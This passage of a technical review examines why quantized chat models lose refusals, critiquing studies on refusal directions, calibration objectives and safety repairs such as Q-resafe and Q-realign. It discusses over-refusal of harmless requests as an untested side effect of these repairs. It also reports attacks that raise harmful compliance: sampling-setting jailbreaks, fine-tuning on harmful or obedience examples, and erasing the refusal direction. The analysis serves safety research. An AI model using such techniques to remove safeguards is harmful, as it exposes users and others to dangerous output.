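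Qwen-2.5-7B still had a flip rate of 79.9% at 4 bits with the system prompt, so close calls can't explain most of its failure. At 2 bits, the prompt raised the flip rate in four of the nine models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 58.1% to 74.4%. Xu and colleagues point out that the runtime also rounds the cached system prompt.

None of these experiments measured the margins. That would mean adding up the probability of every opening that leads to a refusal, then checking whether the requests with the smallest margins are the ones that flip. Hua and colleagues came closest by linking uncertainty to changed answers, but they tested bias rather than refusal.

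### Weak signals in a small subspace

If the signal along the refusal direction is weak, noise that barely disturbs the rest of an activation could drown it out. Xu and colleagues express this with an energy ratio. Let h be an activation made up of d numbers, and let S be the subspace that refusal depends on, with r dimensions. Π_S h is the part of h that lies in S. The ratio is

α = (‖Π_S h‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

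Energy here means squared length, so α compares the average energy per dimension inside S with the average over the whole activation. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the two signal-to-noise ratios are related by

SNR_S = α · SNR_full

An overall ratio of 1,000 and an α of 0.01 give a ratio of 10 inside the subspace.

At a ratio of 10, the signal is typically √10, or 3.2, times the standard deviation of the noise. Whether this is dangerous depends on the refusal threshold. If the model refused whenever the signal was positive, noise would flip fewer than one refusal in 1,000. If it refused only when the signal exceeded 2.2 standard deviations of the noise, the margin would be about 1 standard deviation and noise would flip 16% of refusals. The subspace argument therefore holds only if margins are also thin.

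It also needs four things to be true of the model:

- Refusal depends on the subspace, with no backup elsewhere.
- The subspace has less energy per dimension than average. Having few dimensions isn't enough, as Xu and colleagues' own proof makes clear.
- The noise is about equally strong in every direction. One shared scale makes this roughly true, but separate scales reduce the noise in quiet channels.
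- Perplexity depends on the overall signal-to-noise ratio and not on weak directions of its own.

The preprint's abstract describes safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the full activation. This range comes from the derivation's assumption that α is between 0.001 and 0.01, which would match the observed gap between perplexity and refusals.

An α of 0.01 is a demanding assumption. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the part along a single refusal direction would be only 1/640 of the vector's length. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), which examines activations in Kadadekar's models, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 15.7 units apart in 16-bit Mistral 7B. For α to be 0.01 there, the activations would have to be at least about 5,000 units long. The report doesn't give their length, which would be easy to measure. (These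 are activations between layers, and the ratio could be different for cached keys.)

Xu and colleagues measured how much cache error falls along a refusal direction. When they rounded the most sensitive layer to 3 bits, the error along that direction was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, or 8.2 times as large in Qwen. Most of this gap reflects larger errors in general, since Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large. The share of the error along the refusal direction was 5.7% in Qwen and 3.1% in Mistral.

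Their tests on groups of channels showed no evidence that refusal depends on channels with small activations. In Qwen's first layer, rounding a random half of the channels flipped 254 of 515 refusals, while rounding the half with the smallest activations flipped none. In Mistral's most sensitive layer, rounding a random half flipped 34 of 328 refusals, and rounding the half with the smallest activations flipped 12. This isn't conclusive, because a weak direction could run through channels with large activations. The channels with small activations may also have been rounded in finer steps, if the quantizer set the scale from those channels alone.

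### Calibration objectives and safety-critical weights

GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals on calibration text, without prioritizing the outputs that affect refusal. Suppose a layer has 100 outputs. One quantized version has an error of 0.1 in every output, while another has an error of 1 in a single output and none in the rest. Both have a total squared error of 1. If the model reliably refuses only when that single output shifts by 0.5 or less, the first version will still refuse but the second may not. GPTQ can also increase errors on rare inputs to reduce them on common ones, as in the earlier example with two weights.

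Banterhearts suggests that this happened in its GPTQ builds because the calibration text contained no harmful prompts, but it didn't test that explanation by changing the text. It identifies the text as C4 here but as Wikipedia in its quality report.

Kaya's shuffling experiment is better evidence that the placement of errors matters, because errors of the same size had almost no average effect once shuffled. But Kaya's standard 4-bit format used plain rounding without calibration text, so the experiment doesn't show that the calibration objective is the cause.

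The location of quantization errors would matter most if refusal depended on a small part of the model. Research from 2024 suggested that it does. According to Banterhearts, a study by Chen and colleagues found that about 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of safety behaviour. Kadadekar cites *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei and colleagues, among work that links safety to sparse or structured parts of a model. But even if a model has such parts, 4-bit quantization could leave them intact.

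Banterhearts tested whether quantization damages "safety neurons" more than other channels. At each of five depths in each 16-bit model, it selected the 5% of activation channels whose averages differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. It then ran 50 harmful prompts through the 16-bit and quantized versions. On average, errors in the selected channels were 1.40 times as large as errors elsewhere (Kadadekar gives 1.39), and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 quantized builds.

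The result is consistent, but it doesn't show that quantization damages safety specifically. Channels that differ strongly between two sets of prompts are likely to hold larger values, which tend to have larger absolute errors. Channels that distinguish recipes from football reports might show the same ratio, but Banterhearts didn't run that control. The test also measured errors in activations, so it can't identify the individual weights that refusal depends on.

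### Four probes on 17 builds

Banterhearts ran the neuron test and three others on six 16-bit models, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Two of the others measured the entropy and confidence of the model's first-token probabilities after 100 harmful prompts. Entropy is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly. Changes in entropy and confidence had a correlation of −0.99, so these two tests were almost the same. The last test computed a refusal direction about 65% of the way through the network and compared it with the direction in the 16-bit model.

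The table sets the results beside the refusal losses that Kadadekar found by phrase matching. (A cosine similarity of 1 means no rotation.)

| Build | Refusals lost, points | Change in entropy, nats | Cosine similarity | Direction length, 16 bits = 1 | Neuron error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 68 | −0.394 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 62 | +0.073 | 0.985 | 1.006 | 1.29 |
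| phi-2, GPTQ | 55 | +0.083 | 0.995 | 0.977 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | 48 | −0.147 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ | 25 | +0.031 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 23 | −0.052 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 21 | −0.219 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | about 19 | −0.177 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 1.45 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | 16 | +0.061 | 0.999 | 1.002 | 1.26 |
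| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | about 14 | +0.092 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 1.55 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | 12 | −0.109 | 0.998 | 1.006 | 1.34 |

No probe predicts the losses well. The build with the highest neuron error ratio lost only about 14 points, while the build with the lowest ratio lost 55. The refusal direction barely rotated in any build.

Entropy fell in five of the six GPTQ builds, so the models became more confident about their first token while refusing less. These changes are compatible because entropy doesn't depend on which token is likely, although Banterhearts calls them a paradox. A model with a 60% chance of refusing and a 40% chance of complying has an entropy of 0.67 nats. If those chances become 20% and 80%, entropy falls to 0.50 nats and the model usually complies.

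The first-token results may also have a more basic problem. Banterhearts' description of the probes doesn't mention a chat template, and without one the first token might not have been the start of a reply. At 16 bits, Llama 3.2 1B gave its top token an average probability of only 29%, which is surprisingly low for a model that refused 94% of the harmful prompts in Ollama and usually began with the same words.

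Kadadekar concludes that the probes can't separate dangerous builds from the rest, but the sample was poorly suited to testing this. All 11 quantized builds refused less than their baselines, so there was no build with preserved refusal for comparison. Banterhearts' published averages for "neutral" builds match the four Qwen builds, whose refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points, so the comparison was actually between Qwen and the other models. This also explains the one significant result, that dangerous builds had shorter refusal directions (p = 0.036), because Qwen's directions happen to be long. Phi-2's direction was even longer, yet its refusal rate fell by 55 points.

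Banterhearts also reports a correlation of −0.14 between cosine similarity and RTSI, the score based on refusal wording. The values in its table give about −0.48 instead, and cosine similarity has a correlation of about −0.49 with the refusal losses above. With 11 builds, either of the last two correlations could be due to chance, but builds whose direction rotated further may tend to lose more refusals.

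The change of runtime may also explain why refusals fell while the direction stayed almost the same. Banterhearts probed both the 16-bit and quantized models in Transformers, but its refusal losses compare results from Transformers with results from Ollama. If the change of runtime caused much of the loss, the internal changes would be small, as they were.

### How refusal can fail along an intact direction

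Even if quantization did cause the losses, a stable direction wouldn't rule out damage to the signal along it. Cosine similarity compares only where two directions point. Suppose a model refuses when the activation along the direction exceeds 5. Harmful requests average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones average 0. Refusal could fail in at least three ways:

| | Average for harmful requests | Standard deviation | Threshold | Harmful requests below threshold |
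|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Weaker signal | 7 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
| Noisier signal | 10 | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| Later layers respond less | 10 | 2 | 8 | 16% |

Cosine similarity could be 1 in every row. The direction's length would reveal only the weaker signal, by falling from 10 to 7. Banterhearts found that the length changed by at most 2.3%. At least at the layer it examined, this contradicts its conclusion that the direction was "weakened in magnitude".

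Nobody appears to have measured the spread along the direction, or the threshold, in models with quantized weights. For the KV cache, Xu and colleagues' error measurements come closest, but they cover one layer in each of two models and don't show whether the requests with the largest errors were the ones that flipped.

Banterhearts' probes were also purely observational. The report proposes strengthening the refusal direction in a quantized model to see whether refusals return, but does not include that experiment. It took its directions from a fixed depth and, unlike Arditi and colleagues, did not check that they control refusal. Its harmless prompts included simple questions, such as the capital of France, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic or phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts.

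In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) computed a new refusal direction in each compressed model and found that a single direction still controlled refusal, even where safety had declined. Erasing that direction significantly raised attack success. In Llama 2 7B, AWQ left the direction at the same layer and token position, while pruning, which removes weights, moved it to a different token. With one pruning method, it also moved from layer 14 to layer 12.

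Chhabra and Khalili's ablation therefore shows that refusal in these compressed models still depends on the direction, which Banterhearts' cosine similarities can't establish. The ablation doesn't explain why refusals were lost, because erasing the direction also disables refusal in uncompressed models.

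## How calibration data, training objectives and protected layers change the result

Comparing a quantized model with its original shows what changed but not why. A stronger test is to change one part of the quantization process, keep the number of bits the same and measure refusals again. Kaya did this by changing the rounded values. The 4-bit AWQ models in that study have the same storage format as the round-to-nearest models, so they use the same number of bits.

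On Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ raised the loss on the original model's replies to harmless prompts by 0.080 nats per token, compared with 0.144 for round-to-nearest, yet both made the model more harmful. On Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods raised this loss by similar amounts (0.032 and 0.038 nats per token), but only round-to-nearest made the model more cautious. So the choice of rounded values can change refusals at a fixed bit width, and a method that raises this loss less doesn't necessarily preserve refusals.

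Kaya also scaled the round-to-nearest errors up and down. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion, and reversing every error's sign reversed the direction of the estimated change. At half their real size, the errors barely affected Llama's likelihood but cut its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. This is good evidence that those particular errors caused the shifts, but it doesn't show how to choose better errors.

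### AWQ under altered sampling

*Q-resafe* reports one of the largest safety losses for AWQ. At 4 bits, Llama 2 7B answered 42.4% of harmful requests, while the paper's baseline for the 16-bit model is 0.3%. The comparison is misleading, because the 42.4% comes from an attack that changes the sampling settings, and those settings made the 16-bit model much less safe too:

| Sampling setting | 16 bits | 4-bit AWQ | Increase, points |
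|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 17.3 |

(Top-k sampling picks from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.)

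The right baseline for 42.4% is therefore 25.1%. The paper's text instead compares it with 29.8%, the 16-bit result at a temperature of 0.95. AWQ scored 37.1% at that temperature. Another table lists 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ on the same model but doesn't state the sampling settings. If they were the default settings, the right baseline would be 0.3%.

Even an increase of 17 points may overstate the effect of rounding. Rounding to 8 bits is much finer than rounding to 4, and it changed the rate of harmful answers by only about a point in Kaya's models. Yet with 8-bit AWQ, this model still answered 39.1% of requests at top-p 0.7. Such a small gap between 8 and 4 bits suggests that something else differed from the 16-bit setup, such as the software or the prompt.

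*Q-resafe* also reports attack success rates for bitsandbytes without a safety repair, which are rare, of 19.2% for LLM.int8() and 23.9% for NF4. The paper doesn't state the model, baseline or sampling settings alongside these figures, so they don't show how much quantization changed the attack success rate. The LLM.int8() figure is also hard to reconcile with *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, where LLM.int8() changed the attack success rate on HEx-PHI by at most one percentage point in three models.

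### Training data and calibration data

Three of the methods in *Q-resafe* train the model on example data as part of quantization. They are AQLM, QLoRA and LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights while simulating the effects of rounding. The researchers used harmless conversations from a collection called UltraChat, ten examples that teach absolute obedience without toxic content, and ten AdvBench requests with harmful answers. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 7B:

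| Version | Harmless data | Obedience data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, trained on the same data | not given | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| 4-bit AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| 4-bit LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

(The text disagrees with the tables in places. It gives 73.5% for AQLM with obedience data and 83.7% for LLM-QAT with harmful data.)

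Much of the damage comes from the training, since ten harmful examples were enough to make the 16-bit model answer half the requests. With 100 harmful examples, the 16-bit model answered 80.3% and the AQLM model 81.9%, so quantization accounts for little of the damage in that case. No 16-bit figure is available for training on the harmless UltraChat data, so AQLM's 18.5% could come from rounding, the training or both.

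Harmful text might affect GPTQ and AWQ quite differently from how it affects training. Training on a harmful answer makes that answer more probable. GPTQ instead adjusts the quantized weights to match the original layers' outputs, so harmful requests in the calibration data should make the quantized model respond to them more like the original model, including any refusal.

In the earlier example with two weights, the inputs had a correlation of 0.8 and GPTQ lowered the second weight by 0.32 to offset an error in the first. Suppose harmful requests produce inputs with a correlation of −0.8 instead. If they make up a quarter of the calibration data, the overall correlation falls to 0.4 and GPTQ lowers the second weight by only 0.16:

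| Method and calibration data | Mean squared error, ordinary text | Mean squared error, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| GPTQ, ordinary text only | 0.058 | 0.467 |
| GPTQ, one quarter harmful requests | 0.083 | 0.288 |

The mixed data reduces the error on harmful requests and slightly increases it on ordinary text. In this example, though, GPTQ still does worse on harmful requests than plain rounding. Real inputs may not differ this sharply.

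Published tests of calibrating quantization on safety data are hard to find. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares safety data with general data for pruning, but its AWQ models all use the Pile, a general text collection. Developers could also add harmful requests and refusals to the text used to compute a GGUF importance matrix. According to *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty quantized models in public registries, the matrix's developer found that it improved perplexity most at the lowest bit widths. If refusals followed the same pattern, safety data would matter more at Q2_K than at Q4_K_M.

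A useful experiment would compare several GPTQ models calibrated with the same format and amount of text, varying only the share of harmful requests in that text. One model should be calibrated on harmless chat, because the chat template could itself make a difference. The test should use harmful requests from a different collection than the calibration requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them.

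### Training the quantized model to imitate the original

The repair in *Q-resafe* starts from a quantized model and trains it to answer more like the 16-bit version:

1. Both models answer each prompt in a dataset. The program labels the 16-bit model's answer as preferred (y_w) and the quantized model's answer as rejected (y_l).
2. The program scores each weight by |W_ij · ∇L|, the size of the weight times the gradient of the loss. By default, it selects the top 60% and repeats the selection every 1,000 steps.
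3. It trains two small matrices, A and B, on the pairs of answers, restricting the updates to the selected weights.
4. It rounds the product AB to the low-bit format and adds it to the quantized weights.

The training method is direct preference optimization, with the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π_Q(y_w|x) / π_Q⁰(y_w|x)] − β log[π_Q(y_l|x) / π_Q⁰(y_l|x)])

Here π is the probability that a model gives an answer to prompt x. Q⁰ is the quantized model before the repair, and Q is the model in training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 at β = 1.

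The labels depend on which model wrote the answer, not on whether the answer is safe. If the 16-bit model complied with a request that the quantized model refused, training would favour compliance.

With UltraChat prompts, the repaired 4-bit Llama 2 7B answered 1.8% of harmful requests, up from 0.3% at 16 bits. The repaired Gemma 7B answered 10.1%, compared with 9.2% at 16 bits. The repaired Llama scored 7.14 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, compared with 6.65 at 16 bits. The repair also reduced the attack success rate for NF4 from 23.9% to 5.5%. It worked less well when the training data contained ten harmful examples, after which Llama still answered 13.5% of harmful requests.

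The paper's comparison of training methods helps show which part of the repair matters. These results are for the 4-bit QLoRA and LLM-QAT versions of Llama:

| Repair | QLoRA, attack success | QLoRA, GPU hours | LLM-QAT, attack success | LLM-QAT, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.9% | 3.4 | 12.4% | 8.4 |
| Preference optimization, all weights | 2.4% | 3.8 | 1.5% | 9.6 |
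| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.2 | 1.6% | 1.2 |

Preference optimization restored safety just as well without selecting weights, so the selection saves time but doesn't explain the recovery. In a separate test, updating only the top 20% of weights reduced attack success from 42.2% to 13.9%. The paper doesn't compare this with updating a random 20%, so those weights may or may not be especially important for safety.

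The recovery shows that a low-bit model can still refuse reliably, but not why the refusals disappeared, because preference training can teach a model to refuse regardless of what caused the original loss. The repaired Llama is also larger than the AQLM and QLoRA models, at 3.5 GB compared with 2.8 GB. The main text and appendix give different ranks for A and B, 2,048 and 128, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

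The researchers trained on UltraChat and tested on AdvBench, so they at least checked the repair on unseen harmful requests. They didn't test for over-refusal. Their quality tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, measure general helpfulness and could miss over-refusal.

### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

For AWQ, the researchers tried a training-free version of Q-resafe. They scored the original model's weights, kept the most safety-critical ones at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. At top-p 0.7, attack success fell from 42.4% with AWQ alone to 25.0%, almost exactly the 16-bit result. Across all six sampling settings, attack success stayed within 1.3 points of the 16-bit model's.

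Calling this a 4-bit model is misleading, however. Keeping a share f of the weights at 16 bits gives an average of

16f + 4(1 − f) bits per weight

before counting scales or the record of which weights are protected. If the paper's default of 60% applies here, the average is 11.2 bits. Protecting 5% would bring the average to 4.6. The 8-bit AWQ model did badly in the same test, so extra bits alone may not be enough, but that 8-bit result is itself hard to explain.

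*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses a similar method with a different score:

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

Each I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight θ, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that weight. I_safe is computed on AdvBench and I_gen on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Subtracting I_gen lowers the score of weights that matter for general tasks as well as safety, which Q-resafe's score would still select. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. The paper reports that this reduces both bias and safety losses without retraining, but the protected weights take the same extra memory as in Q-resafe.

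Extra precision in the wrong place may do little for refusals. Kaya's mixed 4-bit and 6-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B lost less likelihood than the standard 4-bit version (0.114 versus 0.144 nats per token), but its harmful answers increased more. When Xu and colleagues rounded Qwen-2.5-7B's KV cache, protecting the first two layers restored most of the model's refusals, but because they rounded the cache, this doesn't show which weights need protection.

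### A contrastive objective

Wee and colleagues changed the objective while keeping the calibration text and bit width fixed. Their method learns rotations and scalings, as OSTQuant does, and then rounds with GPTQ. It calibrates on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful prompts, and quantizes both weights and activations to 4 bits.

The loss compares the quantized model Q with the finished chat model FT and with PT, the pre-trained model before chat and safety training.

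L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, using the chat model's 500 most probable tokens. The second pushes it away from the pre-trained model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models differ most. In the main experiments, α, the strength of the push, is 0.75.

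The researchers compared this loss with three others on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Objective | Perplexity | MMLU (general knowledge) | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit chat model) | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL, all tokens | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| KL, top tokens | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

Adding the push to the top-token loss recovered about half of the lost SafetyBench score, even though perplexity got slightly worse. This is the clearest evidence that the objective matters, but SafetyBench doesn't measure refusal. The largest gain over OSTQuant was on questions about privacy and property, where the score rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. The score on questions about illegal activities rose by 2.8 points.

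The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The gain over OSTQuant was 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2 7B. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.45 points, and the Qwen gain could be due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SafetyBench score was 58.1% at α = 0.5, 60.1% at 0.75 and 59.0% at 1. Wee and colleagues appear to have chosen 0.75 partly from these scores, which would somewhat inflate the headline result. Their method also did better than the alternatives on AdvBench attack success, but they plot this only for Qwen2 7B.

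The push could also cause over-refusal. Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible first tokens, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance. The chat model refuses with a probability of 90% and the pre-trained model with a probability of 20%. With α = 0.75, the loss for three possible quantized models is:

| Quantized model's chance of refusing | Distance from chat model | Distance from pre-trained model | Loss |
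|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 97% | 0.05 | 2.31 | −1.68 |

The loss is lowest for the model that refuses more than the chat model does. Wee and colleagues claim in their appendix that matching the chat model perfectly is optimal when α = 1 and all tokens are included, but the same example contradicts this, because the loss is −1.36 at 90% and −2.26 at 97%. In practice, the method can overshoot only as far as its rotations, scalings and rounding errors allow. They didn't test refusals of harmless requests, so it's unclear whether it does overshoot.

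The method is fast, taking about 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. It needs the pre-trained model as well as the chat model. Wee and colleagues leave weight-only quantization to future work, so they haven't tested whether the loss would help an ordinary 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ model.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model during quantization

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used quantization to repair safety damage from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples, which made the models answer harmful requests. Quantization that closely matched the fine-tuned models would preserve this behavior, so their objective is designed to change how the models respond to harmful prompts.

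They first trained a linear classifier on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. Then they chose the scaling and clipping settings for quantization with a different loss for each kind of prompt:

Harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

Harmful: λ log(1 + exp(−(wᵀĥ + b)))

W and h are a layer's original weights and activations, and Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized ones. The classifier's score is wᵀĥ + b, and λ sets the weight of the safety loss. The first loss keeps the layer's outputs close to the originals. The second, the safety loss, pushes activations from harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the boundary. Before multiplying by λ, it falls from 2.13 at a score of −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2.

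The calibration data consisted of 150 harmful prompts from a collection called BeaverTails and 50 harmless ones. The table shows results with 8-bit weights and activations, for models whose fine-tuning data was 10% harmful:

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
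| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama gave harmful answers to 13.6% of requests and scored 45.4% on MMLU. When the activations were also reduced to 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but the MMLU score fell to 28.4%, close to what guessing would score, and the text became less coherent. Tan and colleagues rightly don't count this as a safety gain. Calibrating only on harmful prompts also produced incoherent text.

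These results show that harmful prompts can be useful in calibration data when the objective treats them separately. Adding the same prompts to ordinary GPTQ may not help, because GPTQ is designed to reproduce the damaged model's outputs. The results also support the idea that refusal depends on keeping harmful and harmless activations apart. However, the damage here came from training, so ordinary quantization may remove refusals in another way.

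The repair took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7B model on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on a faster RTX 4090. The harmful test requests came from AdvBench, so the repair works on prompts outside its calibration set. Over-refusal is again untested, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal it. It is a plausible risk because the classifiers learned to separate BeaverTails from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and may partly respond to alarming topics. The repaired model could then also refuse a harmless question about poisons or weapons.
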